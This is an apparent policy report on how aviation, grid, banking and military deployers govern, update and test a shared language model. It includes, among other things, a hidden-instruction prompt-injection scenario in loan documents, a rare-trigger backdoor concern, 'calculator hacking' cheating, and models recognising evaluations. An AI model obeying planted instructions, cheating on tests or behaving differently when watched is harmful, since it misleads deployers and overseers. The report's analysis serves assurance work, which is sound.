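Good test rules have limited value if too few people apply them, and GAO found staff shortages in two oversight offices. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the secretary told one of them, DOT&E, in May 2025 to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute.

DOT&E also oversees only a small share of "middle tier" programs, which can skip some of the usual acquisition steps to deliver new capabilities sooner. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110 active middle tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this oversight. The 95 or so efforts not on the independent office's list may still have been tested, since the armed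 services run their own tests.

In October, GAO reported on the department's use of "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy while speeding their adoption. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs.

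The department had reported 378 AI uses by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are among them. A respondent's uncertainty also doesn't prove that nobody is monitoring the system, but it is a bad sign, because the people responsible for a system should know who would notice if its answers got worse.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where officials discuss these issues, and address its shortage of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. That is one person for every 126 of the 378 reported uses.

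## Where do the four regimes conflict, and what does a model update set off?

The four customers ask the vendor for different things, but most of their requests do not conflict. An aircraft maker wants records that cover development from the raw data to the finished weights, and a utility wants signed files and a security contact. A bank wants an account of the model's design, and a military program wants a model card. The vendor can supply all of these, and supplying one does not make the others harder.

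Some demands compete for the same staff time. If monthly releases lead to 48 rounds of assurance a year, and each round occupies the vendor's support team for ten working days, the team needs 480 working days a year, about twice what it has. The vendor can hire a second team or release less often.

Two customers' requirements conflict when one shared product cannot meet both, however much the vendor spends. For example, a single hosted copy cannot stay unchanged for an aircraft and also change within 30 days for the military. Separate copies usually solve the problem, but a test result then applies only to the copy the vendor tested.

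### One update under four sets of rules

Suppose the vendor finds that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. A borrower could exploit this by adding white text to its accounts that tells the model to call the company financially sound. The vendor retrains the model to resist hidden instructions and releases the new weights as a security fix.

The maker of ordinary software can often fix such a flaw by changing a few lines, but new model weights may change much more than the flaw. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns a suit by the AI company Anthropic against the Department of Defense. It cites evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like conventional software and must train a new model to replace it. A customer who wants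 the fix therefore has to accept whatever else has changed.

The table assumes that the summarizer runs on the utility's own servers at a high-impact control center and passes the 15-minute test.

| Use | What triggers the duty | What the deployer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | Any change to the approved design | Analyze the effects of the change, verify the new version and obtain approval before installing it | None, unless the FAA orders a correction by a set date |
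| Alarm summarizer (CIP-007) | The release of a security patch | Decide whether the patch applies, then install it or plan another safeguard | At most 35 days between reviews, then 35 days to act |
| Alarm summarizer (CIP-010) | A change to the recorded configuration | Authorize the change, test the security controls and update the record | Tests before and after the change; record updated within 30 days |
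| Credit drafts | Whatever the bank's policy names | Revalidate as far as the policy requires | Set by the bank |
| Fuel planner | Public release of a new model, and the program's own criteria for retesting | Rerun tests and obtain government approval for material changes | A target of 30 days from public release |

In aviation, the aircraft maker begins with a change impact analysis, which identifies the requirements, code and tests that a change could affect. In conventional software, if a programmer corrects the routine that converts wind speeds, engineers can usually show that the routine for aircraft weight is unaffected and skip some of its tests. But retraining may alter every parameter in the model, so the aircraft maker can rule out few effects and has to rerun nearly all the tests.

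The aircraft maker must also classify the change. Under the FAA's rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability or operation, and a company may approve it through a procedure the agency has accepted. A major change needs the FAA's approval. New weights that alter the adviser's recommendations would probably count as a major change. However, the aircraft maker does not have to adopt the new version. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders a correction by a deadline, but only for an unsafe condition. An optional adviser rated level D would seldom create one.

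The utility has firmer deadlines. CIP-007 requires it to review newly released security patches at least every 35 days and to act within another 35 days on those that apply. If the vendor releases the fix the day after a review, the utility may take about 70 days to install it, or longer if it documents another safeguard and a date for completing it. These deadlines would not have applied if the vendor had called the same weights a "quality improvement" rather than a security patch.

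CIP-010 applies once the utility decides to install the new version. The utility must check where the software came from and that nobody has altered it, and identify which security controls the change could affect. At a high-impact control center, it must also test those controls before the change goes live, then confirm afterwards that they still work. Every 35 days, it must check for unauthorized changes. These tests would show whether the new version opened a network port, but not whether it had started to omit a type of alarm.

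New weights might not trigger the change rules if the utility's record lists the application's version number but not the model's. CIP-010-5, which FERC approved in March, extends change management beyond a fixed baseline because virtual systems change so often. That may make it easier to treat new weights as a change in their own right.

The bank has no federal deadline because the model risk guidance ties the depth of review to how much a model changes, and it does not cover generative AI. Suppose the bank's own policy requires revalidation before any new version drafts a live assessment. Analysts can rerun the 400 old loan files in an afternoon because they have already agreed on the correct figures, but a new trial of how many planted errors loan officers catch might take six weeks. The vendor may set a deadline by retiring the old version, say after 60 days. The bank would then have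 to finish revalidation by that date, switch off the tool or use a version it has not fully checked.

The military has the shortest target, under Hegseth's January memo, and the most say over what changes, under NSPM-11. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Department of Defense run security tests and their own evaluations on a new Claude model before it goes into operational use. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with model baselines and people's responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations.

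### Why the vendor ends up with several versions

Suppose the vendor releases a version with a security fix on the first of every month, and every customer takes as long as it is allowed to install each one. On December 31, the military would be running the December version. The utility, 70 days behind, would have October's. A bank that revalidates in January and July would have July's, and the aircraft would still have January's.

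If the utility then reported a fault, the vendor would have to look for it in all four versions. If the fault was in every one, the vendor could train four replacements or persuade three customers to move to a newer version early. Moving them early is cheaper for the vendor but restarts the whole cycle of checks.

Versions can also differ in what they are designed to do. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. A measurement of how well the commercial Claude blocks dangerous requests would therefore be misleading if applied to Claude Gov.

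The reverse problem arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial model the agency was using refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the record contained no sign of malice or negligence. Testing the same requests on Claude Gov might not have revealed the problem.

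### What an unpatched version costs

Once the vendor announces the fix for hidden instructions, attackers know that older versions are vulnerable. The danger depends on who supplies the model's input. The cruise-level adviser reads fuel, wind and turbulence data, so an attacker would first need a way to insert text into one of those feeds. The bank's model reads documents from loan applicants. If the bank receives 3,000 applications a month and one in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, a six-month delay in adopting the fix exposes it to 18 attempts. Loan officers would probably catch some of them, especially if they still read the accounts.

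The bank can reduce this risk without new weights by removing invisible text from documents before the model reads them. The utility could use a similar filter as its documented safeguard. The aircraft maker may also prefer a filter, because it can trace and test one under DO-178C like other conventional code. Filters work well against known tricks but poorly against new ones. They also turn one shared model into four different products, so each deployer has to test its own combination of model and filter.

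An immediate update carries its own risks. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, was concerned that a security control on one system could interfere with other systems needed for reliability, and FERC recognized this concern in its order on virtualization. New weights could cause similar harm. For example, the summarizer might resist hidden instructions but start merging two alarms that operators need to see separately.

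A sensible compromise is to give each deployer a long-term version with a published end date, and to fix urgent flaws outside the weights where possible. The vendor could then test a few versions thoroughly instead of a dozen superficially. This wouldn't meet the military's 30-day target, but the other three customers might agree on one version a year.

### Access to the weights and training data

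Three of the four customers need to know something about the training data, and military testers may want the weights as well. If the weights leaked, a competitor would have most of the product.

A contract can settle much of this by letting reviewers from each sector inspect the data on the vendor's computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and take away only their conclusions. But those conclusions are difficult to share. If a reviewer for the aircraft maker reports that the data are adequate, the bank can't check the reasoning without seeing the same material. The reviewer would also have judged the data against cruising flight, which tells the bank little about whether they are adequate for company accounts.

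Conflicts over classification are harder to resolve through negotiation. If the army trained the fuel planner further on classified records of troop movements, the new weights might reproduce parts of those records, so the army would probably have to classify the weights too. The vendor's ordinary engineers could then no longer examine the new weights.

Secrecy can block information even without such training. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that Claude Gov records. After 18 months of vetting, the company received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. But cleared staff could not tell a utility what they had learned on those projects. A separate classified version protects the secrets, but aviation, energy and finance lose the results of tests against a simulated enemy, which none of them is likely to run itself.

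### Withdrawing a faulty model

Suppose the vendor discovers that the model occasionally confuses pounds with kilograms. It can withdraw the version from its hosted service within minutes, and the bank's loan officers would go back to writing their own assessments. The vendor has no connection to the copy on the aircraft, so the aircraft maker, the airline and the FAA would decide what to do about it. The utility would want a warning first, because losing the summarizer during a disturbance may leave operators worse off than keeping a slightly faulty one. The military's copy is off limits to the vendor under NSPM-11.

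Separately hosted copies can meet all of these demands, but a single hosted copy could not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence contradicting Anthropic's statement that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has deployed it. In March 2026, a senior defense official had warned that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The government later told the court that its real concern was future versions, which the company could tamper with before delivery.

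That concern has some technical basis, since testers can miss behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger. But it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and the court noted that the official record did not explain why testing before deployment would not be enough.

Since the vendor can do no more than warn the military, a contract could require the warning within an hour and name the official who decides whether to keep using the model. The vendor's recall procedure would still be good evidence for the bank, but it would be useless for the copies on the aircraft, in the control room and on the military network.

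### Incident reports and secrecy

All four sectors have deadlines for reporting certain failures:

- The holder of an FAA design approval must report listed events, such as an engine failure or an equipment fire, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred.
- A utility has one hour to report a cybersecurity incident that meets the threshold in CIP-008.
- A bank has 36 hours to tell its federal regulator about a computer-security incident serious enough to require notification.
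- A defense contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident that affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it.

The four deadlines don't conflict, since a vendor that tracked them all could meet them. But they would seldom apply to an ordinary wrong answer, such as an omitted alarm or a misread debt figure. Such an error is neither a cyberattack nor an engine failure, and the deployer could usually correct it without telling anyone.

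The conflict begins when one deployer finds a fault that the others need to know about. Suppose an exercise shows that the fuel planner ignores unit labels in long tables, so it reads liters as gallons. The same fault could make the credit tool read thousands of dollars as millions. The army might classify the report because the tables show how much fuel a brigade carries. The bank generally can't pass on an examiner's findings without permission, and the utility must protect details that would help someone attack the grid.

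A contract could require each deployer to send the vendor a report without the operational details, such as "the model loses unit labels in tables longer than 40 rows". The vendor could reproduce the fault with invented data and warn everyone. This works when the fault is easy to describe and the trigger is not secret. But the vendor could not estimate the error rate without knowing how many tables the army had processed, so the bank would not know whether to expect one bad draft a year or ten a day.

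### Usage limits and "any lawful use"

A vendor would like one usage policy for all its customers, listing the jobs it considers unsafe or unacceptable, but the military wants to use a model for anything the law allows. In 2026 this disagreement led to a lawsuit that has affected customers far outside defense.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for the Department of Defense was looser than its commercial one and permitted work such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

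In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, the department had a legitimate practical objection, since a commander in combat can't wait for a vendor's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies.

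Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and courts have since disagreed about them.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, and that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary that may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department can still choose another vendor.

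The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

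Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. The second designation stands for now. The California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, according to ABC News.

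### The effect on other customers

The February order reached civilian agencies within hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model for its own use, and the Treasury stopped using Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, paused work it was funding that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about remaining associated with it. The agencies were following the president's order, and none of these steps were taken because Claude had failed a test. Lin ruled against the orders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Treasury and the Department of Energy, among others.

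Private companies still face a narrower restriction. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. Many large aircraft makers also build military aircraft. If the vendor in the four-customer example received such a designation, the aircraft maker could keep the cruise-level adviser in an airliner but couldn't use the model in its military work. Hegseth's original order would have forced the aircraft maker to choose between the vendor and the Pentagon.

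The industry group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk. A bank or utility has a related problem, because it could spend months validating a technically sound model and then find that an important partner or government customer may no longer use it.

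A usage limit can work like the operating conditions in an aircraft's approval, which mark for the operator where the supporting evidence ends. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because there wasn't enough evidence to support that use. But it would object to mass surveillance even if Claude did it accurately, so more testing can't resolve that objection.

A contract could allow any lawful use but list the uses the vendor had tested, and require the military to test the rest itself. This would answer the objection about reliability, provided the military ran the tests, but it wouldn't settle the dispute over surveillance. A separate version for the military could remove refusals trained into the commercial model, but this would change its refusal rates and some of its other behavior, which the vendor would have to measure again. Separate hosting wouldn't help, because the parties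 disagree about what the military may do with a model it already controls.

### Which of the four uses has a technical standard?

Each sector has technical documents that might seem to cover its use of the model. The table compares how these documents would treat the general-purpose model and a narrow one trained for the same job.

| Use | Nearest technical document | Would it cover a narrow model? | Does it cover the general-purpose model? | What applies anyway |
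|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft | Yes, up to level C, if developers use supervised learning and freeze the model | No | DO-178C for the software, plus a method agreed with the FAA for the project |
| Alarm summarizer | CIP and operating standards | Its security and its operators, but not its accuracy | The same | Grid operating limits, whatever tools the utility uses |
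| Credit drafts | SR 26-2 | Yes, if it is complex and produces quantitative estimates | No | Safety-and-soundness standards, fair-lending law and examiners' questions |
| Fuel planner | DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes, if developers use supervised learning | No | General rules for operational testing, if a program acquires it as a military system |

No technical standard specifies how to test a general-purpose language model for any of the four uses. For three of them, a deployer could choose a narrower model that a more specific document covers, though the aviation document is not yet final. The utility has no such option because the grid standards set no accuracy requirement for any alarm summary.

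The missing standard is certain to delay only one of the four customers, the aircraft maker, which can't install the adviser until the FAA accepts its evidence. The bank can start using the credit tool as soon as its own policy allows, and the utility can switch on the summarizer once it has met the security and training rules. Supply officers already have GenAI.mil.

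## How much test evidence from one sector counts in another?

Without a technical standard, each deployer has to decide how far to trust test results from elsewhere. Suppose the bank finishes testing first and has 15,000 results. The utility has records of only a few hundred disturbances and would like to rely on the bank's work. The more closely the bank's inputs resemble the utility's, the more the utility can rely on the bank's results.

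### Why a failure rate belongs to a use as well as a model

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software reliability is the reliability of a product in a particular environment, and can vary considerably from one user to another. A model's error rate is therefore not fixed, though people often quote it as if it were.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Both results are correct for their samples, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent.

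The mix of situations that a system meets in use, with their frequencies, is its operational profile. The overall failure rate adds up the contributions of all the types of situation:

overall failure rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Here p₁ is the share of inputs of the first type, and q₁ is the probability that the model fails on an input of that type. For the German pets, the sum is 0.571 × 5% + 0.429 × 15%, or 9.3%.

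Moving a model from a bank to a utility's control room changes how often each kind of input occurs, even if the weights stay the same. It may also change how likely the model is to fail on each kind, because the utility writes a different prompt and gives the model different data.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If a model fails on a fraction q of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

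(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so q ≈ 3/n. Therefore, 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 15,000 support a claim that it is below 0.02 percent. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The calculation depends on several conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list those in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The tests must follow the same distribution as real use, be independent of each other, and number more than 100 with no failures, and the testers must have an adequate way to detect failures.

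A nuclear protection system can come close to meeting these conditions. Engineers tested the one at Sizewell B, a British power station, with 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. Such a system normally resets after each shutdown, which helps keep the tests independent, and the correct response is easy to recognize because the reactor should shut down.

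Tests of a language model can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the bank made its 15,000 tests by rewording the questions about 150 loan files 100 times each. If all the versions for one file tend to pass or fail together, the bank effectively has only about 150 independent tests, and its bound is 2 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a method that lets assessors use test results without assuming independence, by taking their doubts about it into account.

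Detecting failures can be harder still. Reading 15,000 answers takes too long, so testers often have a second language model grade them. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one AI judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4 to 17.4 percent for the same responses from Google's Gemini. The two judges agreed on 97.9 percent of Gemini responses when deciding only whether the model had refused. A vendor that reports no failures should therefore say what counted as a failure and how often people agreed with the judge.

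### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target for large civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this target would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours by the 3/n rule. That is 342,000 years for a single copy of the software, or a thousand years for a fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

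Two 1993 papers concluded that testing cannot provide this proof. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. They put the expected test time at 10 billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also tried to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

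Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that evidence can revise. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure. A strong prior belief that the software is reliable could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief.

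Cheap computing has since weakened the part of the argument about testing time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software receives only one input an hour, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 32 years on one machine. A thousand rented machines would finish in 12 days. But the testers would still need billions of realistic, independent flight situations and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart is much harder for free-text advice than for the Collins cruise-level network.

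Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The cruise-level adviser avoids the need for such reliability because the pilot makes the decision. A clean record at the bank could never justify putting the same model in charge of flight controls. The record's upper bound on the failure rate is 0.02 percent per request, which at one request an hour is 200,000 times the aviation limit.

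### What the bank's tests are worth to the utility

The alarm summarizer has a less extreme target, so the bank's results might still help. Suppose the bank and the utility both count a failure when the model omits an item it should have reported. The bank runs 15,000 independent tests without a failure. Only 75 of them use lists that are out of time order, because bank records are nearly always sorted. Alarms often arrive out of order during a disturbance, and unsorted lists make up 20 percent of what the utility's summarizer reads.

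| | Sorted lists | Unsorted lists | All lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's clean tests | 14,925 | 75 | 15,000 |
| 95 percent bound on the failure rate | 0.02% | 4% | 0.02% |
| Share of the bank's tests | 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Share of the utility's inputs | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The bank's evidence is consistent with a failure rate as high as 4 percent on unsorted lists. These lists are a fifth of the utility's inputs, so they alone could produce an overall failure rate of 20% × 4%, or 0.8 percent, which is 40 times the bank's bound. If the utility summarizes 1,000 lists a year, that means up to eight failures a year, compared with at most one every five years under the bank's bound. The model may handle unsorted lists perfectly, but 75 tests are too few to show it.

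Bishop and Povyakalo derived a general rule for this correction. Assessors find the type of input whose share grows by the largest factor between the tests and the new use, then multiply the old bound by that factor. Here, unsorted lists grow from 0.5 percent of the bank's tests to 20 percent of the utility's inputs, a factor of 40, so the bank's 15,000 tests give the utility only as much evidence as 375 tests on its own inputs would. The rule works only if the tests include at least a few inputs of every type. If 10 percent of the utility's inputs are of a type the bank never tested, the model could fail on all of them without contradicting any of the bank's results.

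### How to get more from earlier tests

The most reliable remedy is to run more tests where they are scarce. In stratified testing, testers choose how many cases of each type to run instead of sampling them at their everyday frequency. Another 2,925 tests on unsorted lists without a failure would bring the utility's bound back down to 0.02 percent, with far less testing than repeating all 15,000.

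In a similar example from Bishop and Povyakalo, only six of 3,000 tests cover a rare type. If that type's share of real use rises by ten percentage points, the bound increases by a factor of about 40, but adding 300 tests of that type limits the factor to 2.3.

Stratified testing assumes that testers have listed the important types and that cases within a type are about equally hard. The type "unsorted lists" might not meet the second assumption. A list with two alarms swapped is probably easier than one that arrives in fragments from three substations, so a sample made up mostly of easy cases would overstate the model's reliability on that type.

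Reweighting needs no new tests. The utility takes the failure rate for each type from the earlier results and averages the rates, weighted by how often each type occurs in its own work, as in the pet example. To do this, it must know its own operational profile, and the vendor must publish results by type, with the number of tests for each. The utility must also assume that an unsorted list is as hard in a control room as in a bank.

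Rare events make the last condition difficult. If engineers expect a situation once in a million inputs but it might occur once in 10,000, the true bound could be about 100 times the calculated one. Wiesbrock proposes modeling the operating conditions with explicit probabilities and demonstrates the method on automatic trains. Weather, track and signals are much easier to model this way than free text. The profile can also shift after deployment, so *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines monitoring the profile with running extra tests when it changes.

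Bayesian methods let the utility start from the bank's evidence and update with its own. In a simple version, an assessor who begins with no opinion and sees n clean tests expects a failure rate of 1/(n + 2). After 300 clean tests of its own on unsorted lists, the utility would expect 0.33 percent. Adding the bank's 75 tests at full value lowers this to 0.27 percent, and counting them at half value gives 0.29 percent. The bank's evidence helps a little, but the utility still has to do most of the testing. It also has to justify the weight it gives the bank's tests, which it can't determine from the tests themselves.

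The method in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) needs only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a stated goal. It then uses the most pessimistic starting assumptions that fit those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that assumptions that are pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another, so one sector can't simply copy another's "conservative" assumptions.

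A model's good record in several sectors gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n earlier projects. An observer with no prior opinion should put its chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same formula, a model that had met its target in three sectors would have an 80 percent chance of meeting it in a fourth. That estimate is generous because it assumes the fourth sector is drawn from the same population as the first three.

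### Do test scores predict behavior in use?

These calculations assume that a test measures what the deployer cares about. *RefusalBench* (2026) examined a common safety measure, the share of requests that a model refuses, on biological research prompts. A good model refuses dangerous requests and answers legitimate ones. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models compared but barely distinguished between the two, so a laboratory that chose the model with the highest refusal rate would have picked one of the worst for its purpose. Grok 4.20 refused only about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but was better at separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

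OpenAI has tested whether evaluations predict how models behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

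In 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they caused trouble before, did so only seven times, about as often as expected by chance. Those prompts also come from real users, so using real prompts isn't enough if the selection distorts the mix.

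Replaying real traffic did not always work either. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. For 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, assuming the old model's rate would continue gave a better forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service, such as how the tools behaved. When a model moves from a bank to a control room, its tools and data feeds change as well as its users.

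The study left out business accounts, access through OpenAI's API and conversations with attached files, which together cover most of the ways the four customers would use a model. It also measured misbehavior, but an honest and harmless model can still misread a balance sheet. To learn whether a finance benchmark predicts errors in loan files, researchers would have to compare several models' scores with their audited error rates at the same bank.

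### Wording, and models that recognize a test

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's test results. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On two benchmarks, one of coding and one of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified the records as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it identified about 90 percent or more of the same records as tests when asked where the conversation came from. A score under the vendor's prompt may therefore be a poor guide to performance under the utility's.

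The study mainly measured how well 12 models recognize tests, using 413 records from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source companies did better than its predecessors.

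A model that recognizes a test when asked may not behave differently during one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that researchers have changed models' safety-related behavior by strengthening or weakening their internal signals of being in a test, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Adding sentences about being tested to open-weight models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers. In a draft report on 32,170 model runs, Jonnalagadda (2026) found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusals better than such sentences did.

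*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently mentioned that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

This is a reason for the four deployers to prefer tests built from their own material. In the OpenAI study, models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The bank's old loan files and the utility's recorded alarms should have the same advantage. Keeping the military's independent test data secret stops a developer from training on the answers, but a model can still suspect that it is being tested.

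### Which of the vendor's evidence transfers?

A vendor usually offers benchmark scores, results from red-teaming (in which testers attack the model) and a record of use by earlier customers. Each contains some evidence that another sector can use directly and some that it should ignore.

| Evidence | Transfers as it stands | Transfers with adjustment | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Examples of inputs on which the model fails | Results by type of input, reweighted to the new profile | The overall score as a forecast of errors |
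| Red-team results | A working attack, as a warning | Success rates, once the deployer repeats the attacks on its own application | A failure to find attacks, as proof that there are none |
| Field experience | A confirmed fault and what triggers it | Counts of uses and failures by type, for the same model version | "A year without incidents" |

Evidence that a model can fail transfers between sectors better than evidence that it rarely fails. A single example proves that the model can drop unit labels from a long table, however each sector uses it, although a filter in the utility's application might stop the error from reaching an operator. A claim that the model seldom drops labels depends on how many long tables it has processed. Red-team success rates are especially easy to misread. Attackers choose their inputs to cause failures, so a 5 percent success rate doesn't mean that 5 percent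 of ordinary requests will go wrong.

Test evidence may need checking even when the same weights are used, if they run on a different computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires an impact analysis if the hardware or software that runs a model differs from what the applicant validated.

Field experience has the great advantage of using real inputs rather than invented ones. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) shows how past safe operation can build confidence in future safety. Its basic model assumes that every demand, such as a vehicle's trip, has the same chance of a mishap, independent of the others. This assumption may hold from month to month at one bank, but it fails when the mix of inputs changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) adds that assessors should use what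 they know for certain about past failures, such as their type, and assume the worst where they are unsure.

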